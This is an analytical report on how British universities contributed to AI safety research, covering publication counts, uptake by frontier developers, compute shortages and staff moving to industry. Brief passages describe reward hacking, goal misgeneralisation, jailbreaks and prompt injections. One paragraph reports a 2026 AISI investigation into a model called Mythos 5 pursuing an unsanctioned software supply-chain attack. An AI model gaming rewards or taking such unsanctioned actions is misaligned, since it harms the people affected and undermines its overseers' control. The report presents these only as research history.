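Leaving aside DeepMind and the existential-risk centres, British universities had a modest influence on the most capable models. They studied several failures that these models turned out to have, and they supplied some of the first people to test the models for the British government. But the companies that build these models rarely used the universities' techniques. Estimates of the universities' share of safety research vary widely with the definition of safety.

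### Counting papers

AI safety research has no accepted definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University wrote a very broad one and trained a machine learning model to find articles that fit it. The prominent topics in the observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* included data poisoning, fairness, explainable machine learning and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Most of the British work on uncertainty, robustness and interpretability would probably fit that definition.

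Britain did fairly well on this definition. ETO's *AI safety* counted 2,471 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a British organisation, or 4% of the world total. The United States had 21%, China 12% and Germany 5%. Britain came third for highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the most cited 10% of each year's articles. It had 313 of these, which was 6% of the world total and about one in eight British articles.

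These figures include companies and existential-risk centres and run two years past 2022, so they don't measure the universities' share before 2023. No British organisation was in the top ten for number of articles or for number of highly cited articles. Oxford had appeared on the highly cited list in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, so the ranking depends partly on the years chosen.

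Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups papers by their citations. They searched it for keywords, then read titles and abstracts to narrow 42 possible groups to eight. These eight groups contained 15,197 papers, about 40% of which were in three groups on robustness. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples.

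Toner and Acharya combined the UK with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so they gave no British figure. Their keywords could also have hidden a British speciality, because they could easily miss much of the Bayesian work at Cambridge and Oxford. The list had no terms for uncertainty or calibration, and it left out "distributional shift" because researchers use that term in many areas of machine learning.

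Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel used a much narrower definition for a database they released in 2020. It covers research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. They left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern, which ruled out most work on adversarial examples and self-driving cars. The same rule would exclude nearly all the British work on dropout, verification and robots.

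The database had 92 technical papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020, not counting blog posts and similar material. Of these, 73 and 50 came from 17 organisations with an explicit interest in the subject, none of which was a British machine learning department. The remaining 19 and 32 came from everyone else in the world, so British departments working without any of the 17 produced at most 21% of the papers in 2019 and 39% in 2020, and probably far less.

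Riedel and Deibel listed Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical work. Two of the four were British, but neither was an ordinary university department. The *TAI safety bibliographic database* was also most complete for organisations that its compilers already knew. In the online discussion of the database, one compiler acknowledged a bias towards safety organisations and said they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. A relevant paper by a Cambridge student with no connection to any of the 17 organisations was therefore less likely to be included.

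The broad count is based on what papers are about and the narrow count on why their authors wrote them, so neither measures whether anyone later used the results on a frontier model.

### Which works did frontier developers use?

The clearest evidence of use is a document in which a developer names the work and applies it. The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, is also useful, but inclusion there shows only that experts thought an idea important.

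Datasets were the easiest things for companies to reuse. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the data Google used to train Flan-PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was one of the largest language models of its time. The data included e-SNLI's human explanations and the questions that UCL's workers wrote for *Beat the AI*. But these two datasets were a small part of a collection of more than 1,800 tasks, and Google's purpose was to make models better at following instructions. Their inclusion is weak evidence that the safety questions behind them influenced anyone at Google.

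Semantic uncertainty is a better example, because the later researchers were working on the same problem. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), by Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares a new method for detecting unreliable answers with semantic entropy, the Oxford method. The new method is meant to distinguish missing knowledge from cases where a question has several right answers, which semantic entropy can't do.

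In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind also used prioritised level replay to choose training tasks for an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent could adapt quickly to new tasks, but it was not a general-purpose model like those people now use for writing or programming.

Goal misgeneralisation spread as an idea, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* explained it using the example of the agent that learned to go to a particular place instead of collecting the coin. The table applies the rule on printed affiliations to ten prominent works. The e-SNLI paper counts as joint because one of its Oxford authors, Phil Blunsom, also listed DeepMind as an affiliation.

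| Work | Affiliations | Use in frontier research, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | University | No clear case |
| Branch and bound for verification | Joint | No clear case |
| e-SNLI | Joint | Part of the training data for Flan-PaLM |
| *Beat the AI* | University | Part of the training data for Flan-PaLM |
| Prioritised level replay | Joint | DeepMind agent, but not a general-purpose model |
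| AMLAS | University | Indirect, through the wider adoption of safety cases |
| Semantic uncertainty | University | Compared with a new method at Google DeepMind |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Joint | Explained in the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Definition of reward hacking | University | No clear case |
| TruthfulQA | Centre and company | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 |

Ten well-known works can't give a reliable rate of uptake, and less prominent papers were probably taken up less often. Still, papers written jointly with companies had no obvious advantage over those from universities alone. *Beat the AI* and the work on semantic uncertainty both reached a large company without a company author. TruthfulQA has the most direct link to a frontier model's safety tests, but the paper lists no ordinary university department.

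Monte Carlo dropout is absent because Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies to networks trained with dropout, and developers of large language models often train without it. Google, for example, trained the original PaLM without dropout. Like Monte Carlo dropout, semantic entropy needs several runs for each answer, but it works however the developer trained the model.

Skalse's paper defining reward hacking is relevant to the most capable models because they do show this failure. Reward hacking is now a standard concern, and Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, its report on how it tested those models, had a section on it. But developers didn't necessarily need the paper to find the problem. The phrase was in use by 2016, and a developer can look for cheating on programming tests without Skalse's theorem.

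AMLAS is hard to credit for a similar reason. Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted the much older idea of a safety case rather than York's particular method.

### From the universities to the government

The researchers had a more visible effect than most of their papers. In June 2023 the government department responsible for technology, which employed about 1,500 civil servants, had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a Cambridge doctorate to join in April. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the department, announced in its first progress report that Yarin Gal would be its research director. Gal kept his post at Oxford.

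David Krueger's role was smaller at first. The Taskforce said Krueger would work with it while it planned its research before the AI Safety Summit that November, and Computer Weekly called the role consultative. Krueger is also described as one of the organisation's founding research directors, so the title may have come later or covered the same work.

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The following February its chair, Ian Hogarth, announced two more research directors in *AI Safety Institute* (2024). They were Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, who would lead work on AI's effects on society, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Two of the three research directors were therefore Oxford academics, though of those two only Gal came from a machine learning group. Krueger left at the same time to return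 to academic work and advocacy, after what Hogarth called "a brilliant six months".

Robert Kirk, who had led UCL's survey of generalisation, and Tomasz Korbak, who had written about KL penalties at Sussex, also later worked at the Institute. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had an Oxford doctorate, but the thesis was on AI governance. Leung joined the government from OpenAI, according to the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce.

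These jobs were influential, since by February 2024 the Institute had begun testing leading companies' models before release. Its work covered misuse, effects on society, models that act on their own, and safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from doing harm. Gal founded the team that tests safeguards. That work is close to the older research on robustness because the testers look for inputs that make a safeguard fail.

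The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 it published an investigation into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain. This was a British government body directly studying a frontier model's alignment failure, which no British university group could have done before 2023.

The universities deserve only part of the credit for this team. The Taskforce named DeepMind, Microsoft, the American non-profits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as places where its early researchers had gained experience. A researcher's appointment also doesn't show that their earlier methods worked. The government needed experts who could judge new evidence and recruit others, and a good research record was a reasonable sign that someone could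 do both.

### The comparison with Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Its researchers worked on how machines could learn what people want, among other problems. Adam Gleave assessed Krueger's application for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 and wrote that only one academic lab, meaning the Berkeley center, had a critical mass in technical safety.

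Gleave was one of Russell's doctoral students, so knew the centre well and may have been better informed about Berkeley than about Britain. Gleave called Cambridge one of the best universities in the world for Bayesian machine learning and praised its mathematics and computer science. But Cambridge lacked a large group of people working on technical safety in the sense relevant to the fund.

The narrow count supports Gleave, since Riedel and Deibel put the Berkeley centre among the four largest contributors. The broad count is less one-sided. ETO credits all of Berkeley with 412 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, equal to a sixth of the British total. Of these, 87 (21%) were highly cited, compared with 13% of the British articles. Berkeley thus had more than a quarter as many highly cited articles as all British organisations together. ETO counts every department, so most of the Berkeley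 articles may have had nothing to do with Russell's centre.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Britain. Russell founded the Berkeley centre out of concern about the long-term future of AI, so a British equivalent might well count as an existential-risk centre, whose papers would not count as university work. If we include the Berkeley centre's work, we should perhaps also include that of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The remaining difference is that Russell's centre was part of a leading computer science department, while the Oxford institute was part of the philosophy faculty.

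A critical mass of researchers did not guarantee that developers would adopt a lab's main idea. The Berkeley centre was best known for a proposal in which a robot starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them by cooperating with that person. The companies that trained the first successful chatbots relied instead on people's comparisons of model outputs, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed in 2017.

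### Was robustness research safety research all along?

Many researchers would reject the narrow definition that makes British departments look marginal. Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness first among their unsolved safety problems, and described it as building systems that endure extreme, unusual or adversarial events. They compared this to preventing disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which an engineer can help do without holding any view about human extinction.

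Dan Hendrycks later explained in a forum post that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He argued that mostly the same research areas, including adversarial robustness, matter for that risk too. If he is right, Riedel and Deibel's rule excludes some useful work because of the researchers' motives.

Training a language model against a reward model is a search for text that the reward model scores highly, much like an attacker's search for an image that a classifier gets wrong. Better defences against adversarial inputs could therefore also reduce reward hacking.

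Later events support part of the argument, since robustness and uncertainty, both already research subjects in 2016, proved relevant to advanced AI. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are failures of robustness, and they affect the most capable models. Wrong answers that sound confident are a problem of uncertainty, and the Oxford group that had worked on dropout later developed semantic entropy for language models. The government also chose a specialist in uncertainty as its first research director.

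The evidence that the remedies mattered for the most capable models is much weaker. Research on invisible changes to pictures, a type of adversarial example, produced no reliable defence against jailbreaks, and verification still can't handle large language models. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems. They also found that much of the work on reward learning had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. A broad definition of safety research includes all of this work, even if it helps little with frontier models.

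Motive seems to have affected which problems people chose. Krueger was already worried about extinction when he worked on goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, and the goal misgeneralisation project began at AI Safety Camp. Few researchers in ordinary departments were studying either problem at the time. By contrast, Gal's group developed semantic entropy from a long-standing interest in uncertainty, which did not require worrying about extinction.

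## How far did a shortage of computing power limit the work?

Companies trained the largest models, so academics who wanted to study them needed similar machines or access to the companies' models. British universities were short of both before 2023, but much of their safety research could be done without them.

### What British researchers could use

Neural networks train fastest on graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. The standard GPU for training large models from 2020 to 2022 was Nvidia's A100. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of them, according to the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). Zoubin Ghahramani, then both a Cambridge professor and a vice president at Google, led the review panel.

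The panel counted 984 A100 GPUs across three machines, with 456 in Tursa, 320 in Wilkes3 and 208 in Baskerville. Tursa belonged to DiRAC, a facility mainly for theoretical research, so nearly half of the total wasn't meant primarily for AI. By comparison, OpenAI used 10,000 GPUs in 2020, and Meta used 21,400 A100s in 2022, nearly 22 times the British total.

Britain's most powerful public machine, ARCHER2, couldn't make up for the shortage because it ran on ordinary processors, which are much slower than GPUs at training neural networks. The machines with GPUs were busy. Baskerville, for example, ran at 82% of its capacity in 2022, which is close to the practical maximum because the jobs running at any moment rarely fill the whole machine.

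The panel also put Britain's share of the world's computing capacity at 1.3%. That figure is a poorer guide to capacity for AI, because it seems to come from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers that includes machines like ARCHER2 but leaves out many companies' clusters.

JADE, a shared machine run by an Oxford-led consortium, was the first national facility designed for machine learning. The first version had 176 GPUs, according to the University of Oxford's *£3m awarded to Oxford-led consortium for national computing facility*. Its successor had 504 V100 GPUs, the model before the A100, and served more than 20 universities, according to insideHPC's *Oxford, Atos in Deal for Nvidia 63-Node DGX System* (2020). An equal split would have given each university no more than about 25 GPUs. Researchers who simulate molecules also used JADE, according to the University of Oxford's *JADE*.

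The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and the consultancy Technopolis asked researchers what they needed. Technopolis announced the resulting report in *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023). Half of the respondents said that the available compute didn't match their requirements, and about half used commercial cloud services, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy*.

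These sources cover AI research in general. CEDA's survey invitation, *Your current and future needs for AI* (2022), was for anyone developing or applying AI in their work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pointed out that the government's review had only a short paragraph on the new risks of compute-intensive AI.

Some evidence comes from one safety group, the Cambridge lab that David Krueger joined in 2021. It had about two GPUs per student, scattered over many small servers and workstations. A student there told the Long-Term Future Fund that the shortage limited which experiments were possible and wasted time, and Krueger planned to spend part of the fund's grant on more computing. Two GPUs per student was low, but perhaps not extraordinary. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics around the world for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that a typical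 respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time.

### How long would GPT-3 have taken?

OpenAI needed about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it manages 40% of that. The time needed with n of them is

3.14 × 10²³ / (n × 0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) seconds

Training GPT-3 would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s. A group with 20 would need about four years, roughly the length of a doctorate, and a student with two would need 40 years. Britain's public A100s could therefore have trained GPT-3 in a month, but only if they had been connected into one machine and used for nothing else.

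The group with 20 A100s would also run out of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and 20 A100s hold at most 1.6 terabytes. The group would have to keep part of the model in slower memory, so training would take longer than the estimated four years.

The estimate for 1,000 A100s, about 29,000 A100-days, is probably optimistic too. French researchers trained BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, on 384 A100s for four months, or about 47,000 A100-days, although they used somewhat more text.

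Universities could train much smaller models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how many days it would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models, with carefully tuned software. Their estimates use software from 2024, so a student before 2023 would probably have needed longer.

| Parameters | Days on two A100s | Days on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 7 | 2 |
| 410 million | 25 | 6 |
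| 1 billion | 36 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 148 | 35 |
| 6.9 billion | 488 | 77 |

The largest of these models is about a 25th of the size of GPT-3.

### Experiments that were out of reach

Safety researchers often need to train many models and compare them, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with 100 maze agents. A student with two A100s would have needed about ten years to do this with 100 language models of a billion parameters each. All 984 public A100s together could have done it in about a week.

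University groups didn't have enough computing power to retrain a model the size of GPT-3 without some of its data to see whether it became safer. They also couldn't train a series of very large models on human feedback to see whether reward hacking got worse with size.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured how far academics worldwide had fallen behind industry. Among notable models that used far more compute than most others of their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and academics alone made one.

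The shortage of GPUs was only part of the reason. Besiroglu and colleagues also pointed out that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom universities rarely employ. In the Turing survey, 62% of respondents wanted many more research software engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues added that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which don't need much compute.

### Access to model weights

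Academics didn't always need to train a large model, because they could learn a lot from an existing one. But OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let outsiders use the model only over the internet. This was enough for TruthfulQA, which only required answers to questions, but not for Voita and Titov's probes, which need a model's internal activations, or for the Edinburgh editor, which changes a model's weights.

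Sometimes access to a model limited the work far more than computing power did. Shah and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralisation in Gopher needed only a short prompt and very little computing. A Cambridge student could have designed the test but could not have run it, because DeepMind had not released Gopher.

Even a model with open weights could be expensive to use. Heim and Anderljung (2022) noted in *Future of Compute Review*, their evidence to the government's panel, that BLOOM needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run. A suitable machine cost more than $199,000 at launch, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund's whole grant to Krueger.

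Heim and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, were particularly worried that outside experts would be unable to examine the most powerful models. They recommended structured access, which lets people use a model under controls while its weights stay with the host. Besiroglu and colleagues cited GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B as examples of models with such programmes for academics. How much this helps depends on the controls, since a researcher who receives only a model's text output still can't use a probe.

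### Was compute the main obstacle?

A shortage of computing power probably did not limit most British safety research before 2023. Skalse's theorems on reward hacking needed no GPUs, and Oxford's early verifiers ran on a laptop or a single processor core. The agents that went to the wrong corner of a maze were far smaller models than GPT-3. Faster computers alone would not have made it possible to verify large language models.

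However, researchers tend to choose projects they can finish. If they were short of GPUs, we would expect them to do theory and small experiments, so we can't tell from their finished papers what they would have done with more computing power. The Cambridge student's complaint suggests that the shortage did rule out some projects.

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), a study of 171,394 computer science papers, found that large technology companies and universities in the world's top 50 had both become more prominent at major AI conferences since 2012. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the growing gap between large companies and other universities to compute. York, Sussex and Bath were outside the top 50, but Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, UCL and Edinburgh were in it, which makes it harder to argue that a shortage of compute held these five back. However, the study counts a paper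 about a small model the same as one about a large model, so it can't show whether the five were keeping up with companies on large models.

A shortage of computing power is a particularly weak explanation for Britain's small part in reverse-engineering language models. From June 2021 anyone could download GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose weights take up about 12 gigabytes and fit on one good GPU. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which changed thousands of facts in GPT-J at once, came largely from academics at MIT and Northeastern University. A well-equipped British group could have done similar work.

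Academics could also apply for time on machines abroad. The UK Government review says that researchers from Imperial and DeepMind won 850,000 GPU-hours on a German supercomputer for a quantum chemistry project. That is more than the roughly 700,000 GPT-3 would need, by the estimate above. A safety group could have made a similar bid, but few had a partner like DeepMind or the engineers to use so much computing power.

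The shortage limited which models British researchers could study more than it limited their ability to do useful work. It was most serious for those who wanted to learn how training makes a large model safe or unsafe, because open weights and structured access don't help much with that question.

### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The panel asked for at least 3,000 new top-end AI processors, and the government paid for more than twice as many. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to Rooke's *STFC DRI Overview* (2025). Dawn, in Cambridge, has more than 1,000 Intel processors, according to STFC's *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*.

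Isambard-AI's advertised speed is 21 billion billion operations a second, but that figure is for very imprecise arithmetic. At the precision assumed for GPT-3, each chip does about 990 trillion operations a second. If each chip achieved 40% of that speed, the whole machine could train GPT-3 in less than two days. The machine is about 18 times as fast as all the public A100s the panel counted put together.

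No single group gets the whole machine. At the end of 2025, one access route offered smaller companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about nine GPUs running for three months, and routes for larger projects had not yet opened (UK Government, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). The JADE II cluster stopped running jobs in November 2024 (University of Sheffield, *JADE II (Tier 2 GPU cluster)*). The government has since announced £76 million for four more national computing resources, but these are for every field from genetics to history (UKRI, *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*).

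Companies have meanwhile moved much further ahead. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). At that rate, it would grow about 150-fold in three years. Companies made nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The British government has commissioned a survey, Technopolis & London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, to help estimate the country's demand for compute up to 2035.

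The new machines are nevertheless big enough for many experiments that were impractical in 2022. Isambard-AI could train those 100 billion-parameter language models in about a day, and it can run open models as large as Kimi K2. But British academics still need the developer's permission to examine a closed model's internals.

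## How far did losing staff and graduates to industry limit it?

Many researchers and graduates of British universities went to work for the companies that had the computing power the universities lacked. Large studies have measured this move to industry, but they use worldwide or American data on AI in general. For British safety research, the evidence is mostly individual careers and the lists of former members that some groups publish, so we know much more about the move than about how it affected the universities' research.

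### Surveys and complaints

The Guardian published an article in 2017 on why universities were losing their best AI scientists. In 2018 Hannah Boland of the Daily Telegraph reported that Silicon Valley companies were raiding British universities, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). The Telegraph had surveyed 150 people who had earned postgraduate degrees or held research posts at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, UCL or Oxford Brookes.

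Flood (2018) reported in the *Telegraph* that about a third of the specialists who had left these institutions worked for Silicon Valley companies. Just over a tenth had gone to North American universities, about as many to smaller American companies, and one in seven to British start-ups. Hellard, in *Britain's tech talent is facing an AI brain drain*, described the same third as a share of those who had left the country. On that reading, the third could be a small part of the 150.

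The survey is weak evidence on either reading, because it was small and covered all of AI. A single survey also can't show whether losses were growing. Counting employers doesn't show who left Britain, since a researcher at DeepMind works for a Silicon Valley company without leaving London.

Professors were worried about losing people to industry. Research Professional News reported that Maja Pantic of Imperial asked a seminar "who will educate these people if all academics go to big companies?" David Hogg of Leeds found it hard to advise postdocs to stay when companies had offered them top salaries. Even Chris Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, wrote of a "depletion of talent in academia" in *UK has a window of opportunity to lead the AI revolution*.

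Nick Jennings, then a vice-provost at Imperial, thought the departures made sense for each person but harmed students, universities and eventually the companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Warning over brain drain of European AI talent to industry* (2018). He wanted contracts that let people work for a university and a company at once, and government money to top up academic salaries. A minister told the House of Lords that the government has since funded fellowships to attract and keep AI researchers, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

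### Following researchers through papers and payrolls

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked researchers' moves between institutions using the affiliations listed on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. They assigned each researcher, each year, to the institution on most of that person's papers, so that an internship or brief visit wouldn't count as a move. Of the 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years, 4,751 (8%) started in academia and later moved to a company.

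The most prestigious universities lost the most people to industry. A quarter of moves out of the top five institutions in a ranking of scientific research were to industry. In any given year, academics who had published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to leave than similar academics who had not. The gap shrank to about 19% after Jurowetzki and colleagues allowed for citations, number of papers and professional connections, which suggests that companies wanted highly cited people as well as deep learning skills.

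The researchers matched each mover with a similar academic who stayed. Movers gained about eight percentile points in citation rank compared with their matches, then lost about 0.7 points a year, so the advantage would disappear after roughly ten years. In a later study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and two new co-authors found that movers' research also tended to become less novel.

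This method misses people who join a company and stop publishing, because no paper lists their company affiliation. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by linking papers to American payroll records for 42,000 AI researchers.

Researchers found that the share of academics moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. If nobody returned, a department would lose about 20% of its researchers over ten years at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one. Pay is an obvious reason. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in academia, both in 2015 prices. Offers have since gone much higher. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years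 to one researcher.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved to industry with people who moved between universities, since both groups had chosen to change jobs. Three years after moving, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison and obtaining about six times as many patents.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) also found that people who joined top technology companies published less, an estimated loss of about 1,000 public AI papers a year. Having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised an author's chance of moving to a top company within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with similar authors whose papers were rejected, so academic success itself influenced whom companies hired.

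Researchers who publish less after moving to industry aren't necessarily doing less research. A company might use an unpublished safety method to improve its own model, but other developers couldn't adopt the method and outsiders couldn't check it. None of these studies separates safety from the rest of AI or gives a British figure for how much less researchers published after they moved.

### Where the British researchers went

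The Telegraph's two prominent examples of departing professors were Zoubin Ghahramani, who became Uber's chief scientist, and Neil Lawrence, who joined Amazon. British universities did not lose either of them entirely. Ghahramani later joined Google but was still a Cambridge professor in 2023, and Lawrence returned to academia in 2019 as Cambridge's DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. Murray Shanahan, who worked on Animal-AI, became a researcher at DeepMind but remained a professor at Imperial.

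Students are a better guide to the overall flow into industry, because there are more of them and some groups publish where they went. One such group is Yee Whye Teh's machine learning group in Oxford's statistics department. Most of its research was not about safety, though Teh worked with Gal's group on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The University of Oxford's *People : Group* lists 70 former members and gives a job or place of study for 66.

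| Role in Teh's group | Companies | British universities | Universities and institutes elsewhere | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford doctoral students | 28 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Postdocs and research fellows | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 44 | 5 | 15 | 2 |

Two-thirds were at companies, including 15 at Google DeepMind. Of the 34 people with Oxford doctorates, over four-fifths were at companies and only one was at a British university. These are recent jobs rather than first jobs, and the page mostly gives no city, so it is unclear how many of the 44 stayed in Britain.

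Gal's group, OATML, is closer to the subject. It lists 15 former doctoral students, whose later careers varied. Aidan Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere, Joost van Amersfoort joined Google DeepMind, and Tim Rudner went to New York University as an assistant professor and faculty fellow, according to a 2022 announcement in OATML's *News*.

The fourth, Lewis Smith, changed subject as well as employer. At Oxford, Smith worked on uncertainty, including the single-pass method with van Amersfoort, Teh and Gal. By 2024 Smith was publishing with Google DeepMind researchers on ways to break a language model's internal activity into simpler parts, according to ML Anthology's *Smith, Lewis*. Since leaving the university, Smith has also jointly supervised a project that used such tools to analyse collections of text.

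Some people from these groups went directly into applied safety work. Mrinank Sharma, who is on Teh's list, later led safeguards research at Anthropic. According to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, Robert Kirk of UCL interned at Meta and, by the fourth year of his doctorate, was also a research scientist at the government's AI Safety Institute.

The most visible departure in British alignment research was Krueger's move from Cambridge to another university, Montreal, so industry pay doesn't explain it. The move didn't leave all his students without a supervisor at Cambridge. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, for example, has worked on AI safety there under both Krueger and Rich Turner.

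### Did Britain lose the work?

The case that industry hiring did serious harm depends mainly on the loss of supervisors. Tom Rainforth, one of the few former postdocs on Teh's list who stayed at Oxford, runs a group of around ten doctoral students, according to OATML's *Tom Rainforth*. If each doctorate takes four years, a group that size produces about 25 graduates in a decade. A university that loses such a supervisor and can't find a replacement also loses those graduates and the projects that pass from one student to the next.

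Someone who supervises 25 doctorates in a decade needs only one of those students to take over eventually for the field to keep its size, so the low number of graduates who stayed in British universities doesn't prove that there was a shortage. Losses matter more when a field needs to grow quickly, as safety research did. A department that wanted to double its safety staff had to compete with companies for the same few people, and many of the strongest candidates could earn far more elsewhere. In alignment, though, British universities had few supervisors to begin with, so company recruitment can explain only part of the shortage.

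Moves to industry may also have helped the research, because people who joined companies, or worked for a company and a university at once, could continue it with better equipment. Deep ensembles, for example, were invented at DeepMind by three people, two of whom, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Charles Blundell, are on Teh's list of former members. The method usually gave better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout, so research on uncertainty gained from work done at DeepMind. A move could also give a researcher access to models that outsiders couldn't examine, such as Gopher.

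Universities also gained money and ideas from industry. A Google fellowship paid for Gal's doctorate under Ghahramani, according to OATML, the group Gal later founded. In *Group Collaborators and Affiliates*, OATML thanks companies for studentships, computing power and unrestricted grants. In 2020 it held a workshop with Google on reliable machine learning. Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette of UCL held posts at Facebook AI Research when they worked on choosing training levels by regret.

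Academics can still set the agenda when they work with companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They found that academics led most collaborations with industry and that the resulting papers differed little in content from other papers. But joint papers by academics and companies made up only 3.6% of AI research in Europe, compared with 9% in the United States, according to figures from the publisher Elsevier reported in the Times Higher Education article.

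Joint posts also have drawbacks, because a professor who spends half the week at a company has less time for students, and the company may have a say in what the professor publishes. Jurowetzki and colleagues warned that companies might discourage research that conflicted with their commercial interests, citing Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. Akcigit and colleagues thought universities were well placed to do long-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies might neglect. That is a reasonable argument for keeping people in universities, but they didn't test it with their data.

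The favourable account seems stronger for research on uncertainty, where former members of British groups kept making progress at DeepMind, than for training new researchers. Companies can supervise students and offer internships, but they have less reason than a university to build up a new field's teaching staff. Industry hiring therefore probably did more to slow the growth of British safety research than to reduce the research already under way.

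Better data could test how far these losses limited research. Researchers could list everyone who did safety-related doctoral or postdoctoral work at a British university between 2015 and 2022, and record each person's later employers, cities, research topics, publications and students. They could then compare those who joined companies with similar people who stayed. Departments could add how long posts were vacant and how many good applicants they rejected because nobody could supervise them.

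Industry hiring did real damage if projects ended when supervisors left and departments turned students away. But much of the work continued under a different employer if most of those who left kept working on safety in London, publishing and supervising at about the same rate. British payroll records could show where researchers worked and when, as American ones did for Akcigit and colleagues, but somebody would still have to read the papers to decide which were about safety.

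## What kinds of safety research did funders and academic careers reward?

The government offered AI researchers fellowships to keep them in British universities. Before 2023, these fellowships funded safety research on robustness, uncertainty and verification, mostly for uses such as driving and medicine, but alignment had no separate funding scheme.

### The Turing AI Fellowships

The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes a £46 million initiative to retain, attract and develop AI researchers. The initiative produced 25 fellows before 2023. The Alan Turing Institute announced five in 2019. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, added 15 mid-career researchers in November 2020 and five senior ones in October 2021.

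Six of the 25 project titles contain the word "safe", "robust" or "trustworthy".

| Fellow | Announced | Project title | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | 2019 | Democratizing safe and robust AI through public challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning | Using deep learning safely in industry |
| Ivan Tyukin | 2020 | Adaptive, Robust, and Resilient AI Systems for the Future | Stability and correcting errors |
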